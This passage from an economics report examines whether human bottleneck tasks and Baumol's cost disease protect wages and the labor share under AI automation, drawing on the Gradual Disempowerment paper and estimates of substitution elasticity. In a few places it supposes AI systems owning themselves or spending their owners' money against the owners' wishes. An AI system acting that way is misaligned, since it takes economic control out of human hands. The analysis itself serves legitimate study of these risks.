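If the owners of AI outbid Betty for her field, she ends up in one of the worst situations that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes. In the paper's account, firms, governments and individuals hand over one task after another as AI comes to do each better or more cheaply, so no AI system has to plot to take power. The argument depends on institutions ceasing to need people, so it matters a great deal whether people keep doing some bottleneck tasks.

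### Why the economy serves people

Kulveit and colleagues think that markets serve people fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. About 60 percent of US GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. (The two figures overlap because the first divides GDP by who earns it and the second by what it is spent on.) Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and the customer earns money from her own job.

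If AI removed the need for workers, most households would have less to spend, because they live on wages, unless income were redistributed on an unprecedented scale. Firms would then have less reason to make what those households want. People would also lose ways of deliberately influencing the economy. Employers could replace strikers with software, and a boycott would achieve little if the boycotters could not have bought much anyway. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and would steer more of what consumers buy.

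People who lose their wages would not necessarily lose their collective buying power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will no longer earn wages but finds the economic argument for disempowerment unconvincing as stated. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition among copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them at more than 50 percent. On this view, a few people would probably end up with most of the economic power, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but give little reason to expect this on a large scale.

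Neither side of this disagreement relies on the cost disease, since the critic concedes the point about wages at the outset. But human bottleneck tasks would still matter to the disagreement, because they would spread income among everyone who can do the work, whereas only a small fraction of people own much capital.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or a basic income, but the labor share tends toward zero and people have less and less influence over what the economy produces. GDP might grow quickly while most activity goes into computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. The carers in the previous section were partly in this position when they could still buy nearly as much as before but received only a tiny share of total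 income.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think an early sign could be rising prices for resource-intensive goods that people use, while entertainment and other products of cheap cognitive labor become abundant.

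When haircuts become expensive through Baumol's cost disease, barbers earn more, because their labor is the scarce input. If food becomes expensive because data centers have bought up farmland and electricity, the extra money goes to the owners of land and power stations. A household might mistake this for the cost disease, but rising prices for necessities don't prove that human work is keeping its value.

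Absolute disempowerment also conflicts with Restrepo's result that wages stop growing but stay above zero. His result assumes that one more worker always adds something to output. A reader of *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a researcher on gradual disempowerment, doubts this assumption because slow and error-prone people might create more work for AI systems than they save, and then nobody would have a reason to hire them at any wage.

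### The cost disease in the text and in the chart

An economist might object that Kulveit and colleagues ignore Baumol, and they never use the words "Baumol" or "bottleneck" in the paper. They use "complement" once, in the chapter on culture, where they write that AI could "not only complement, but gradually replace" human thinking. In the chapter on the economy, they never explain that automating some tasks can raise the pay for the others.

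Kulveit and colleagues in effect accept that bottlenecks protected workers in the past, but they do not expect this to continue. They point out that the calculator automated arithmetic but still required a person who understood how to apply it. In this report's terms, that understanding was the bottleneck task. They expect AI to be different because it can increasingly do both parts of the job. Citing work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, while AI could compete with people in nearly all cognitive work.

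The chapter does not adequately support that expectation. The 60 percent of GDP that goes to labor pays for both manual and cognitive work, but the argument that AI will replace people is almost entirely about cognitive work. If AI could do all cognitive work but no manual work, electricians and nurses would become the bottleneck. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, a milder version of this case, wages outside cognitive occupations end up much higher than they would without AI, but the labor share still falls.

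The paper's one chart reflects Baumol's cost disease more closely than its text does. It is a simplified version of Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which the fraction of tasks left to people falls to zero by a fixed date. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines take over the last task. The rise is an effect of the cost disease, and it ends once people have too few tasks left for their labor to be scarce.

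Kulveit and colleagues' chart includes Baumol's mechanism as a temporary stage, though their text does not discuss it. The charge that they ignore Baumol is therefore only partly right. But the chart is not evidence that the stage is temporary, because they assume from the start that human tasks run out.

Other people who study these outcomes discuss bottlenecks openly. The organizers of a workshop on the world after AGI published Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which covers how the economy's bottlenecks have changed through history. They recommended it to almost anyone who discusses an economy without human labor.

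### Scenarios in which wages hold up

In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham points out that the chart is modeled on only one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the baseline AGI scenario. In their business-as-usual scenario, where the complexity of human work has no maximum, people keep their share of income, at least at first.

Nottingham was initially drawn to the second picture. She quotes Trammell's remark that many people now do narrow versions of work that once belonged to a "scribe" or "philosopher" and made up less than 1 percent of tasks. If work can keep branching like this, people may never run out of things to do. She would like AI to make people more capable so they can keep moving on to harder tasks.

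Even with an endless supply of tasks, wages in Korinek and Suh's model collapse if machines take over the remaining tasks too quickly. Nottingham, again crediting Trammell, concedes that high wages give firms a reason to automate, so automation may not stay slow. She concludes that labor could lose its share of income even if tasks are endlessly complex.

Her criticism of the chart still holds. Someone who sees only one curve cannot tell how much it depends on a disputed assumption about the limits of human work.

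Weak links also make the process less gradual than the paper's title suggests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a labor share that "gradually tends toward zero." In the earlier example from Korinek and Suh's model, with σ at 0.2, most of the fall in labor's share comes late, during a period when machines take over less than a tenth of the tasks. With bottlenecks this tight, people's economic position could look secure for most of the transition and then deteriorate within a few years.

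*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society can put off much of the work on this problem because it will develop slowly and become easier to understand. That is less reassuring if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, since people would then have less time to react. Kulveit and colleagues want to track human influence with measures that include the labor share, but the labor share would give little warning in such an economy. A more useful measure would be how many of the remaining human tasks machines could already do for slightly more than the current wage.

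### What lasting bottlenecks would protect

If machines never take over some essential tasks, Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that people would keep much of the influence they might otherwise lose, because firms would still have to pay them and states would still need them. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labor, taxes and military service. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. By contrast, "rentier states," which live on oil or similar revenue, can be less responsive to the public.

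If a government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wages equals labor's share of income. If that share fell from 60 percent to 5 percent, the government could neglect its workers' health and education with little effect on its budget.

Wages from indispensable work also have an advantage over redistribution because they depend less on the government's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on state payments, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. An employer who cannot do without an electrician has to pay her even if the government is not benevolent.

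But bottleneck tasks mainly protect the people who can do them. If repairing equipment were the last human task in an army, the government would have to keep its mechanics loyal but could ignore most other people. A temporary loss of leverage might also have permanent effects. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation, wages collapse and don't start to recover until around year 9. In that time, a government that no longer needs its citizens could take away rights they would later struggle to win back.

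How long people expect a bottleneck to last matters too. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors who get their revenue from AI will face the incentives of a rentier state. He expects them to stop paying to educate people, employ them or support the unemployed, because they will see no return on it. A human bottleneck task would restore some of that return, but the return on education comes slowly. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably begin work around 2040 and could still be working in the 2080s. A government that expects the bottleneck to last fifteen years has good reason to look after its current electricians, but little economic reason to educate that child.

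Kulveit and colleagues call a similar process "anticipatory disinvestment." Firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, so they need AI sooner. Some figures on young workers fit this pattern. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's analysis of American payroll records. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 13 percent in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers has held steady or grown.

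This is partly what the bottleneck argument predicts, since experienced workers have practical judgment that has been hard to replace with AI. But people acquire that judgment in junior jobs. If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experts. Experts' pay will then rise, giving firms more reason to automate expert work too. We cannot tell from the figures how much of the decline is due to AI, because other economic changes affected hiring in the same years.

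### Who does the buying

Labor's share of income could stay high without any bottleneck in production if customers valued services because humans perform them, as in Trammell's model. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider this possibility, but their argument suggests two ways it could fail.

The first concerns who the buyers are. Economic models usually treat people as the only final buyers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may come to command a growing share of resources, and an AI system would presumably not care whether a person had played the violin. Suppose people spend 99 percent of their money on human services, but AI systems control 90 percent of all spending and buy no human services. Labor then receives about 10 percent of total spending instead of 99 percent. This would require AI systems to have their own money, or to spend their owners' money in ways the owners would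 not have chosen.

People's tastes might also change, which a model that takes tastes as fixed leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions, mentors and therapists to spread because they can supply patience and affection that many people have trouble finding elsewhere. Someone who grows up with them may feel less need for human company and be less willing to pay for it. AI systems could also become much better than today's advertisers at influencing what people want.

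Both points matter for the more optimistic models, in which people keep earning because other people prefer them to machines, but they matter little for models such as Restrepo's, in which the labor share falls to zero anyway.

### Whether people could keep tasks human

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that would deliberately create human bottlenecks. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may do in certain fields, and tax AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors. Many current rules have the opposite effect, because minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions apply to workers and not to AI. For example, the clerk in Jones and Tonetti's model costs $40 an hour and processes 20 forms an hour. If payroll taxes raise that cost to $46, a machine that costs $10 an hour has to process only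 4.3 forms an hour to replace the clerk, instead of 5.

Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more output a rule sacrifices, the more a firm can gain by evading it, and countries that reject such rules may end up with the strongest economies. Korinek and Suh's calculations support this worry, since the cost of slowing automation to protect wages keeps growing. Nottingham also dislikes reserving jobs for people because she thinks it would sacrifice growth to protect current jobholders.

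Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects more resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier generations of displaced workers. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses better than the United States.

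Jedlička does not discuss bottleneck tasks, but he mentions "protected roles" as one possible response to job losses. If unions or governments secured enough of these roles, people would keep doing some tasks long after machines could do them. However, he acknowledges that the direct effects of past resistance to machines were often short-lived. His examples are the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

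Timing is also a problem. A strike works best while the employer has no substitute for the strikers, so workers can demand the most while they still do bottleneck tasks. If Korinek and Suh are right, that is also when wages are rising and workers feel the least need for protection. By the time wages collapse, a strike would no longer cost employers much.

Nobody knows how long workers will have this bargaining power. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that the bottleneck argument is strong for 2026 to 2029 but considerably weaker for 2030 to 2034. The essay's reasoning is that AI can help remove bottlenecks, and that new companies built around AI can avoid the office politics and outdated systems that slow older ones. The dates come from the author's own model of how much friction slows AI adoption in different industries, and the essay does not give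 the numbers behind them.

That is plausible for obstacles inside organizations, but many of the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that machines can't yet do. A new company can do without its older rival's approval meetings, but it still needs an electrician to wire the building.

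## Evidence on how well tasks substitute for one another

An unfinished wiring job can delay a whole building because extra plumbing can't make up for it. Most of the models described so far assume that the economy as a whole works this way, with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one. Nobody has measured σ directly, because statistical agencies collect figures on industries, products, workers and machines, but not on tasks. Economists instead infer it from how buyers reacted when some products became relatively expensive and how firms reacted when machines became cheap.

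### Baumol's predictions in US data

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions by comparing US industries from 1948 to 2001. The prediction about prices held up best. The products of industries with slow productivity growth clearly became more expensive relative to those of other industries. These industries' output also fell relative to the rest of the economy, so buyers did not keep purchasing everything in fixed proportions. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in industries where productivity grew fast. Overall productivity growth tended to fall as the slow industries' share of the economy rose. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* finds that US prices from 1990 to 2020 still fit Baumol's model.

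The evidence on spending is weaker. In an early draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus noted that slow industries in his earlier results tended to take a rising share of spending, but the relationship was only marginally significant. If quantities fall while spending shares rise slightly, σ is between zero and one, and probably closer to one. For example, if σ is 0.8 and a product's relative price doubles, its relative quantity falls by 43 percent and relative spending on it rises by only 15 percent.

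The draft also contains a more direct test. Nordhaus took about 90 categories of consumer spending, from housing to food, and asked whether spending grew faster on the products whose relative prices rose. A positive coefficient means that it did, and one minus the coefficient gives a rough value for σ between products:

| Period | Coefficient | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
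| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The pooled estimate of σ is below one, but its margin of error, about 0.63 to 0.99, nearly reaches one. The estimate for the most recent period is above one, though it is too imprecise to rule out a value slightly below one. US consumer spending since 1990 gives little support for assuming a σ of 0.3 over the next fifty years.

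The test also has a bias that could make σ look too low. People buy more of many services as they get richer, and services are often the products whose relative prices rise, so spending on them can grow because of income rather than price. Nordhaus assumes that these income effects are unrelated to changes in relative prices, but the research Imas cites attributes over three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes.

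By this measure, the cost disease has had little effect on growth. For a group of products with reliable price data, which made up about a third of GDP in 2012, shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Most of that came from gasoline, which drivers keep buying when it gets expensive. Without gasoline, the figure is 0.015 points. Nordhaus attributes the small effect to the fact that the spending shares of industries with fast and slow productivity growth had barely changed in two decades. Services also include telecommunications, whose relative prices have fallen, so spending can shift toward services without shifting toward slow productivity growth.

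Tasks within a single production process probably substitute for one another less well than consumer products do. A hospital, for example, cannot replace anesthesia with more surgery. These figures are for consumer products, so they do not refute a low σ between tasks.

### Substitution between machines and workers

Jones and Tonetti rely on a different kind of evidence, estimates of how readily firms replace labor with capital. They cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who review earlier estimates and argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. Young (2025) puts it at 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) at 0.5 to 0.7. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate 0.54 from data on nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019.

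Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, get higher figures of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. Jones and Tonetti say earlier estimates are almost invariably below one, but Autor and Kausik cite studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5.

The differences may look small, but they have large consequences. If σ between tasks were as high as each of these estimates, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give the following gains in GDP from making all cognitive work free:

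| Source | Elasticity between capital and labor | GDP gain at that σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 19% |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | 31–50% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 | 61% |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 50–158% |
| Autor and Kausik, eleven countries | 0.72 | 184% |
| Autor and Kausik, United States | 0.92 | More than 10,000% |

The last row shows how sensitive the formula becomes as σ approaches one, and is not a forecast. Autor and Kausik's method uses an approximation that is accurate only when the elasticity is near one, so it is poorly suited to detecting a value of 0.3. Their estimate for the eleven countries is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of one.

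### Why σ between tasks is probably lower

All these estimates measure substitution between capital and labor, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper bound on σ between tasks. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.3 and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers. If people and machines kept the same tasks, firms would use about 3 percent more machinery per worker. But cheaper machines also lead firms to automate some tasks that people used to do, which might add another 2 percent. An economist who sees only the total of 5 percent will report an elasticity of 0.5 rather than 0.3.

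The argument depends on machines and people being perfect substitutes within each task. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes dance videos, which requires dancing and writing the software to broadcast it. If people do all the dancing and machines write all the software, the choice between people and machines is the same as the choice between tasks. But the dancing might combine human performers with a computer-generated backdrop. The measured elasticity then reflects substitution both within and between tasks, and it can be lower than the elasticity between tasks, σ, if people and machines are hard to substitute for each other within each task.

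They add that coordinating the tasks is itself a task, and firms sometimes change how they do it. A retailer that moves from shops to a website, for example, needs different tasks. Studies that follow firms for only a few years may miss such reorganizations and so underestimate how well tasks substitute for one another.

The estimates are even less reliable as a guide to machines that can do whole jobs. They come from decades when machines took over parts of jobs and people did the rest, and when relative prices changed modestly. Nobody knows whether the same elasticity would hold if the price of cognitive work fell a thousandfold. Once a machine can do every task in a job, the employer no longer has to consider whether more of one task can make up for less of another. A low σ makes the last human task valuable, but we can't use it to predict whether machines will learn to do that task.

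Even within a single industry, estimates of substitution can depend on what researchers count as an input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well compute and researchers' work substitute for each other in AI research. In its main model they substitute strongly, so AI systems that do the researchers' work could speed up progress without many more chips. A second model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on the most advanced AI systems. Its elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra research work would achieve little without more chips. The data on compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

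### What computers earn

Computers provide a simpler test, because few other inputs have become so cheap so fast. If tasks substitute poorly, computers' share of income should shrink as computing power becomes abundant, however useful computers are. Jones and Tonetti find that this share rose in US private business from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent even though firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000.

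Bontadini and colleagues' estimates support the same conclusion. When the price of computers, software and communications equipment falls by 10 percent, labor's income rises by about 4 percent relative to the income from this equipment. The estimates exclude the software industry, where substitution might be easier, and the data end in 2019.

Households behaved differently. Nordhaus notes in his draft that computers became about 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other consumer products, while their share of consumer spending rose from roughly 2.0 to 2.6 percent in the decade after 2000, as it would with a σ of 1.25. He did not find this pattern consistently across other information technology. The share may have risen because people kept finding new uses for computers, such as watching films and storing photographs. Firms do something similar when they automate a new task. In both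 cases, spending on computers can grow even if computers substitute poorly for everything else.

Computers' share of income has declined since 2000, which suggests that cheaper computing lowered the share more than new uses raised it, at least until AI investment surged.

The balance may have begun to change. Bontadini and colleagues track the income earned by digital capital up to 2024 and find that the share going to software, including software and AI research, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the increase occurred in industries that produce software, while the digital share rose only modestly in the rest of the economy.

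Part of that difference comes from how statisticians treat cloud computing. If a bank buys its own servers, the income they earn counts as the bank's capital income. If it rents the same computing power from a cloud company, statisticians record the rent as an expense, and the capital income appears at the cloud company. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back, the digital share outside the software industry rises noticeably, but their adjustment includes ordinary data storage as well as AI.

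Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated in July 2026, shows that computers and other information equipment are back to their early-2000s share of all the equipment firms own. Software is a growing share of firms' combined stock of software and research.

These figures suggest a partial reversal, but they do not show that σ has risen above one. The increase in software's share began five years before ChatGPT was released. It may reflect large profits at a few companies, or AI doing tasks that software could not do before. The value of firms' equipment also rises as soon as they buy chips, even if the chips never earn much. A better test would be whether AI's share of income keeps growing after computing becomes cheap and plentiful again.

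### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus uses the term "economic singularity" for a point beyond which improvements in computing and AI rapidly increase economic growth. In his basic model, labor and information capital (computers and software) together produce everything, and the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between them. If σ is below one, information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is above one, its share approaches 100 percent and growth keeps accelerating, because information capital produces more information capital.

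He simulates an economy in which σ is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but the economy grows so large that wages also soar, and by year 80 they are growing by 200 percent a year. This result depends on labor remaining an imperfect substitute for capital, unlike in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where wages collapse.

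The model suggests several signs of an approaching singularity. In the draft, Nordhaus checked six of them against US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014:

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Average of 1.3% a year since 1949, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
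| Capital gets cheaper relative to wages ever faster | Prices fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | No |

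In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level in the US around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implied an even later date. The published version of the paper concluded that the singularity was not near.

A linear trend is a poor basis for predicting when an accelerating process will reach a given point. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on past automation, economies with completely different futures look the same for about 75 years. Nordhaus's model also treats labor and capital as two fixed inputs, so machines cannot take over people's tasks. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below one therefore rules out a singularity in his model but not in Jones and Tonetti's.

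The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has updated the exercise with 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's published list. It leaves out σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. In July 2026, the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output, productivity and energy use were growing at roughly their usual rates. Four indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation, gave mild evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of business assets consisting of software and research gave strong evidence.

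But the lab calls the evidence "strong" if recent data are at or above the 95th percentile of the range it would expect had the indicator stayed at its 2010 level. An indicator that was already rising before modern AI can get this rating just by continuing to rise. The lab allows this deliberately, because a long upward trend may itself be part of a transformation, but it means the capital share's rating does not show that AI has had any effect.

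### The fall in the labor share

As capital's share of income has risen, labor's has fallen. In the 1950s, economists commonly treated a constant labor share as a basic fact about growth. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) reports that by 2022 the US labor share was at its lowest since the Great Depression, about 5 percentage points lower than in 1929 and 7 points lower than after the Second World War. The global labor share has fallen by about 6 points since 1980, with declines in most European and Asian countries.

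The size of the fall in the labor share depends on how economists treat the self-employed. An Uber driver's earnings are partly pay for her time and partly a return on her car, and tax records don't separate the two. Karabarbounis calculates that the US labor share in 2019 was 57 percent if none of the income of unincorporated business owners counts as pay for work, and 65 percent if all of it does. He prefers to divide their income in the same proportions as income in the rest of the economy, which gives 62 percent. The gap between the extremes is larger than the decline since 1929, so comparisons over time make sense only if the method stays the same. Autor and Kausik, for example, cite a much steeper fall, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019.

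If σ is below one and machines only get cheaper at tasks they already do, the labor share should rise. Its decline could mean that capital and labor substitute more easily than most estimates suggest, or that firms automated new tasks fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, as happens in *Data-Driven Automation* whenever tasks are complements or weak substitutes. Economists have also blamed causes other than technology, such as globalization, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause but says this is not necessarily the dominant view.

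A calculation by Jones and Tonetti supports the explanation based on new tasks. When they treat the economy as having only two inputs, capital and labor, the data imply that capital became 1 percent less effective each year between 1950 and 2023. Machines were improving rapidly in those years, but the decline makes sense if firms kept spreading them over more tasks, leaving less capital for each. Young found the same pattern in other data. The labor share could therefore have fallen even though σ was below one throughout.

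Pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in labor's share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that caused it also raised output. But they assume competitive markets. If companies gained their larger share through market power, workers would have lost pay without a matching gain in output.

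### Wages in the slow sectors

In Baumol's model, pay in the slow sector keeps up with pay in the fast one. Mendieta-Muñoz, Rada and von Arnim (2019), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share Across Sectors*, find that this link has been weak. They divide the US private economy, excluding real estate, into 14 sectors and separate changes in the labor share between 1948 and 2017 into the effects of pay, productivity, relative prices and which sectors people work in.

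Their results clearly show the cost disease. Workers moved into sectors with slow productivity growth, prices in those sectors rose relative to others, and productivity growth in the whole economy declined. But the growing sectors paid less on average, and their wages did not catch up, though Baumol's model predicts they would. In manufacturing, pay kept pace with productivity until 1979 and then fell far behind, while the sector's share of employment kept shrinking.

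Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues interpret this as the reverse of a process described by the economist Arthur Lewis. In Lewis's account of poor countries, factories can hire from a large pool of underemployed farm workers without raising wages much. In the US, they argue, people who could not find work in the most productive sectors took low-paid jobs in the slow ones. The number of people willing to work for low pay also held down wages in the productive sectors, so owners there kept more of the gains from rising productivity.

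The move into slow sectors still supported labor's share of income, because workers receive a larger part of the income in those sectors. Baumol's model predicts this effect when machines can't do the work, and Hubmer's finding that richer households buy more labor-intensive products is consistent with it. The labor share would have fallen further without this move, but low wage growth within sectors, especially manufacturing, had a larger effect after 1979.

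Average pay by sector is an imperfect test of Baumol's mechanism because it depends partly on the skills of each sector's workers. The figures also leave out government, and therefore public schools, one of the best-known examples of the cost disease. They count executives' salaries and some of their stock options as labor income, which probably makes the fall in ordinary workers' share look smaller than it was.

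The weak link between prices and pay is a reason for caution about forecasts, such as Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI greatly raises pay for work it cannot do. Workers who left manufacturing after 1979 moved into jobs that machines could not easily do. Demand for that work grew, but so did the number of people competing for it, and most of them did not become well paid.

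## Which tasks stay human, and for how long

American workers who left manufacturing after 1979 could at least move into other work, because machines could not do most of it. Economists disagree about whether such work will always exist. If people keep inventing tasks that machines cannot do, bottlenecks could support wages indefinitely. If the supply of human tasks is limited, it matters which tasks last longest and how well they pay until machines can do them.

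### Whether new tasks keep appearing

The historical record supports optimism about human work. Most Americans today work in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives "dance therapist" as an example and argues that new human tasks seem to have multiplied faster than machines have replaced old ones. Nottingham cites Trammell's example of the "scribe," whose work now supports many narrower occupations. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) models this pattern, with machines taking over old tasks while people create new versions that suit human workers better.

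Korinek and Suh think counting job titles is misleading, because they see new jobs as new combinations of old abilities. A US database of occupations lists teaching economic theory as a single task, but Korinek and Suh break it into much smaller pieces, such as recalling a theory, answering questions and noticing from students' faces how well they are following. People had these abilities long before anyone taught economics.

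Simple arithmetic shows how their view could fit the historical record. Suppose people have 30 basic abilities and every job needs a different set of five. That allows 142,506 possible jobs. When machines have 25 of the abilities, 63 percent of those jobs still need a person. When machines have 29, a sixth still do. Once machines have all 30, no job needs a person, however many new jobs are invented. Both sides would therefore expect a long history of new human jobs before full automation, so that history cannot settle what happens afterward.

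Korinek and Suh's argument depends on there being a fixed list of abilities and on machines eventually acquiring all of them. Nobody has written such a list, and the abilities may not be fully separable, since a machine that can explain a theory and recognize a confused face might still fail to do both at the right moment. But new jobs probably protect workers less than they used to. Engineers once had to design a machine for each new task, which could give people years of work before the machine arrived. An AI system that follows written instructions can attempt a new job on the day someone describes it.

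### Work that concentrates on what is left

Even if no new tasks appear, workers can spend the time that automation frees on their existing tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others more carefully.

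Suppose a lawyer has ten hours for a case with five tasks, and the quality of her work on each task equals the number of hours she spends on it. A machine can do any of the tasks with a quality of 2, the same as she achieves when she divides her time equally.

| Tasks the machine does | Lawyer's hours on each remaining task | Quality of the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 78 |
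| 2 | 3.3 | 148 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | none left | 32 |

Handing three tasks to the machine makes the result more than six times as good, although the machine does none of them better than the lawyer did. The whole gain comes from the extra time she has for the other two tasks, and handing over a fourth would make the result worse.

A much better machine would replace the lawyer entirely. She can give the last task all ten hours, so the firm will automate it only when the machine's quality exceeds 10, five times her original level.

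Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will exaggerate job losses. They also find that workers' income can rise as long as automation is partial.

Whether lawyers as a group gain depends partly on how much more work their clients bring them. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that cheaper and better legal advice may attract enough new business to keep everyone employed, but that if it doesn't, the same cases will need fewer lawyers.

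Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) focuses on how automation changes the value of expertise. Gans illustrates the idea with an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, and wages can rise while employment falls. If the software does the hardest part instead, more people can do the job and its pay may drop, even though it still needs a person.

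A task is less likely to stay human when it falls between automated ones, and people can lose such a task while they still do it better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps and allow AI to do several in a row. If a report needs three steps, for example, AI might do the first and last well, while a person does the middle one better, in five minutes. If every handover to AI takes ten minutes of instructions and checking, sharing the work takes 25 minutes of human time. Letting AI do all three steps takes less, even if the person needs 15 minutes to brief it and repair the middle step. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

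### Physical work

Many forecasts treat physical work as the bottleneck that will last longest. Robots are already useful in factories, but automating one stage often changes the whole process very little. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders cables in a motor factory. In a run of just over five hours, it failed twice in 324 operations, and each repair took about 47 seconds. The robot raises the estimated output of its production stage by 81 to 99 percent, but raises the factory's output by only about 5 percent, because the stage takes up little more than five of the 53 minutes needed to make each motor. Even if the stage took no time, the factory's output would rise by only 11 percent.

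Soldering the same cable hundreds of times is about as predictable as physical work gets, whereas rewiring an old house or lifting a frightened patient involves conditions that nobody can arrange in advance.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives a numerical example of how long physical work might stay human. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking over rough ground, can require far more computation than reasoning. The example assumes that replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, or ten million times as many. If compute grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and can start on physical work after 92. The labor share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent and later to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, machines could start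 on physical work after 27 years.

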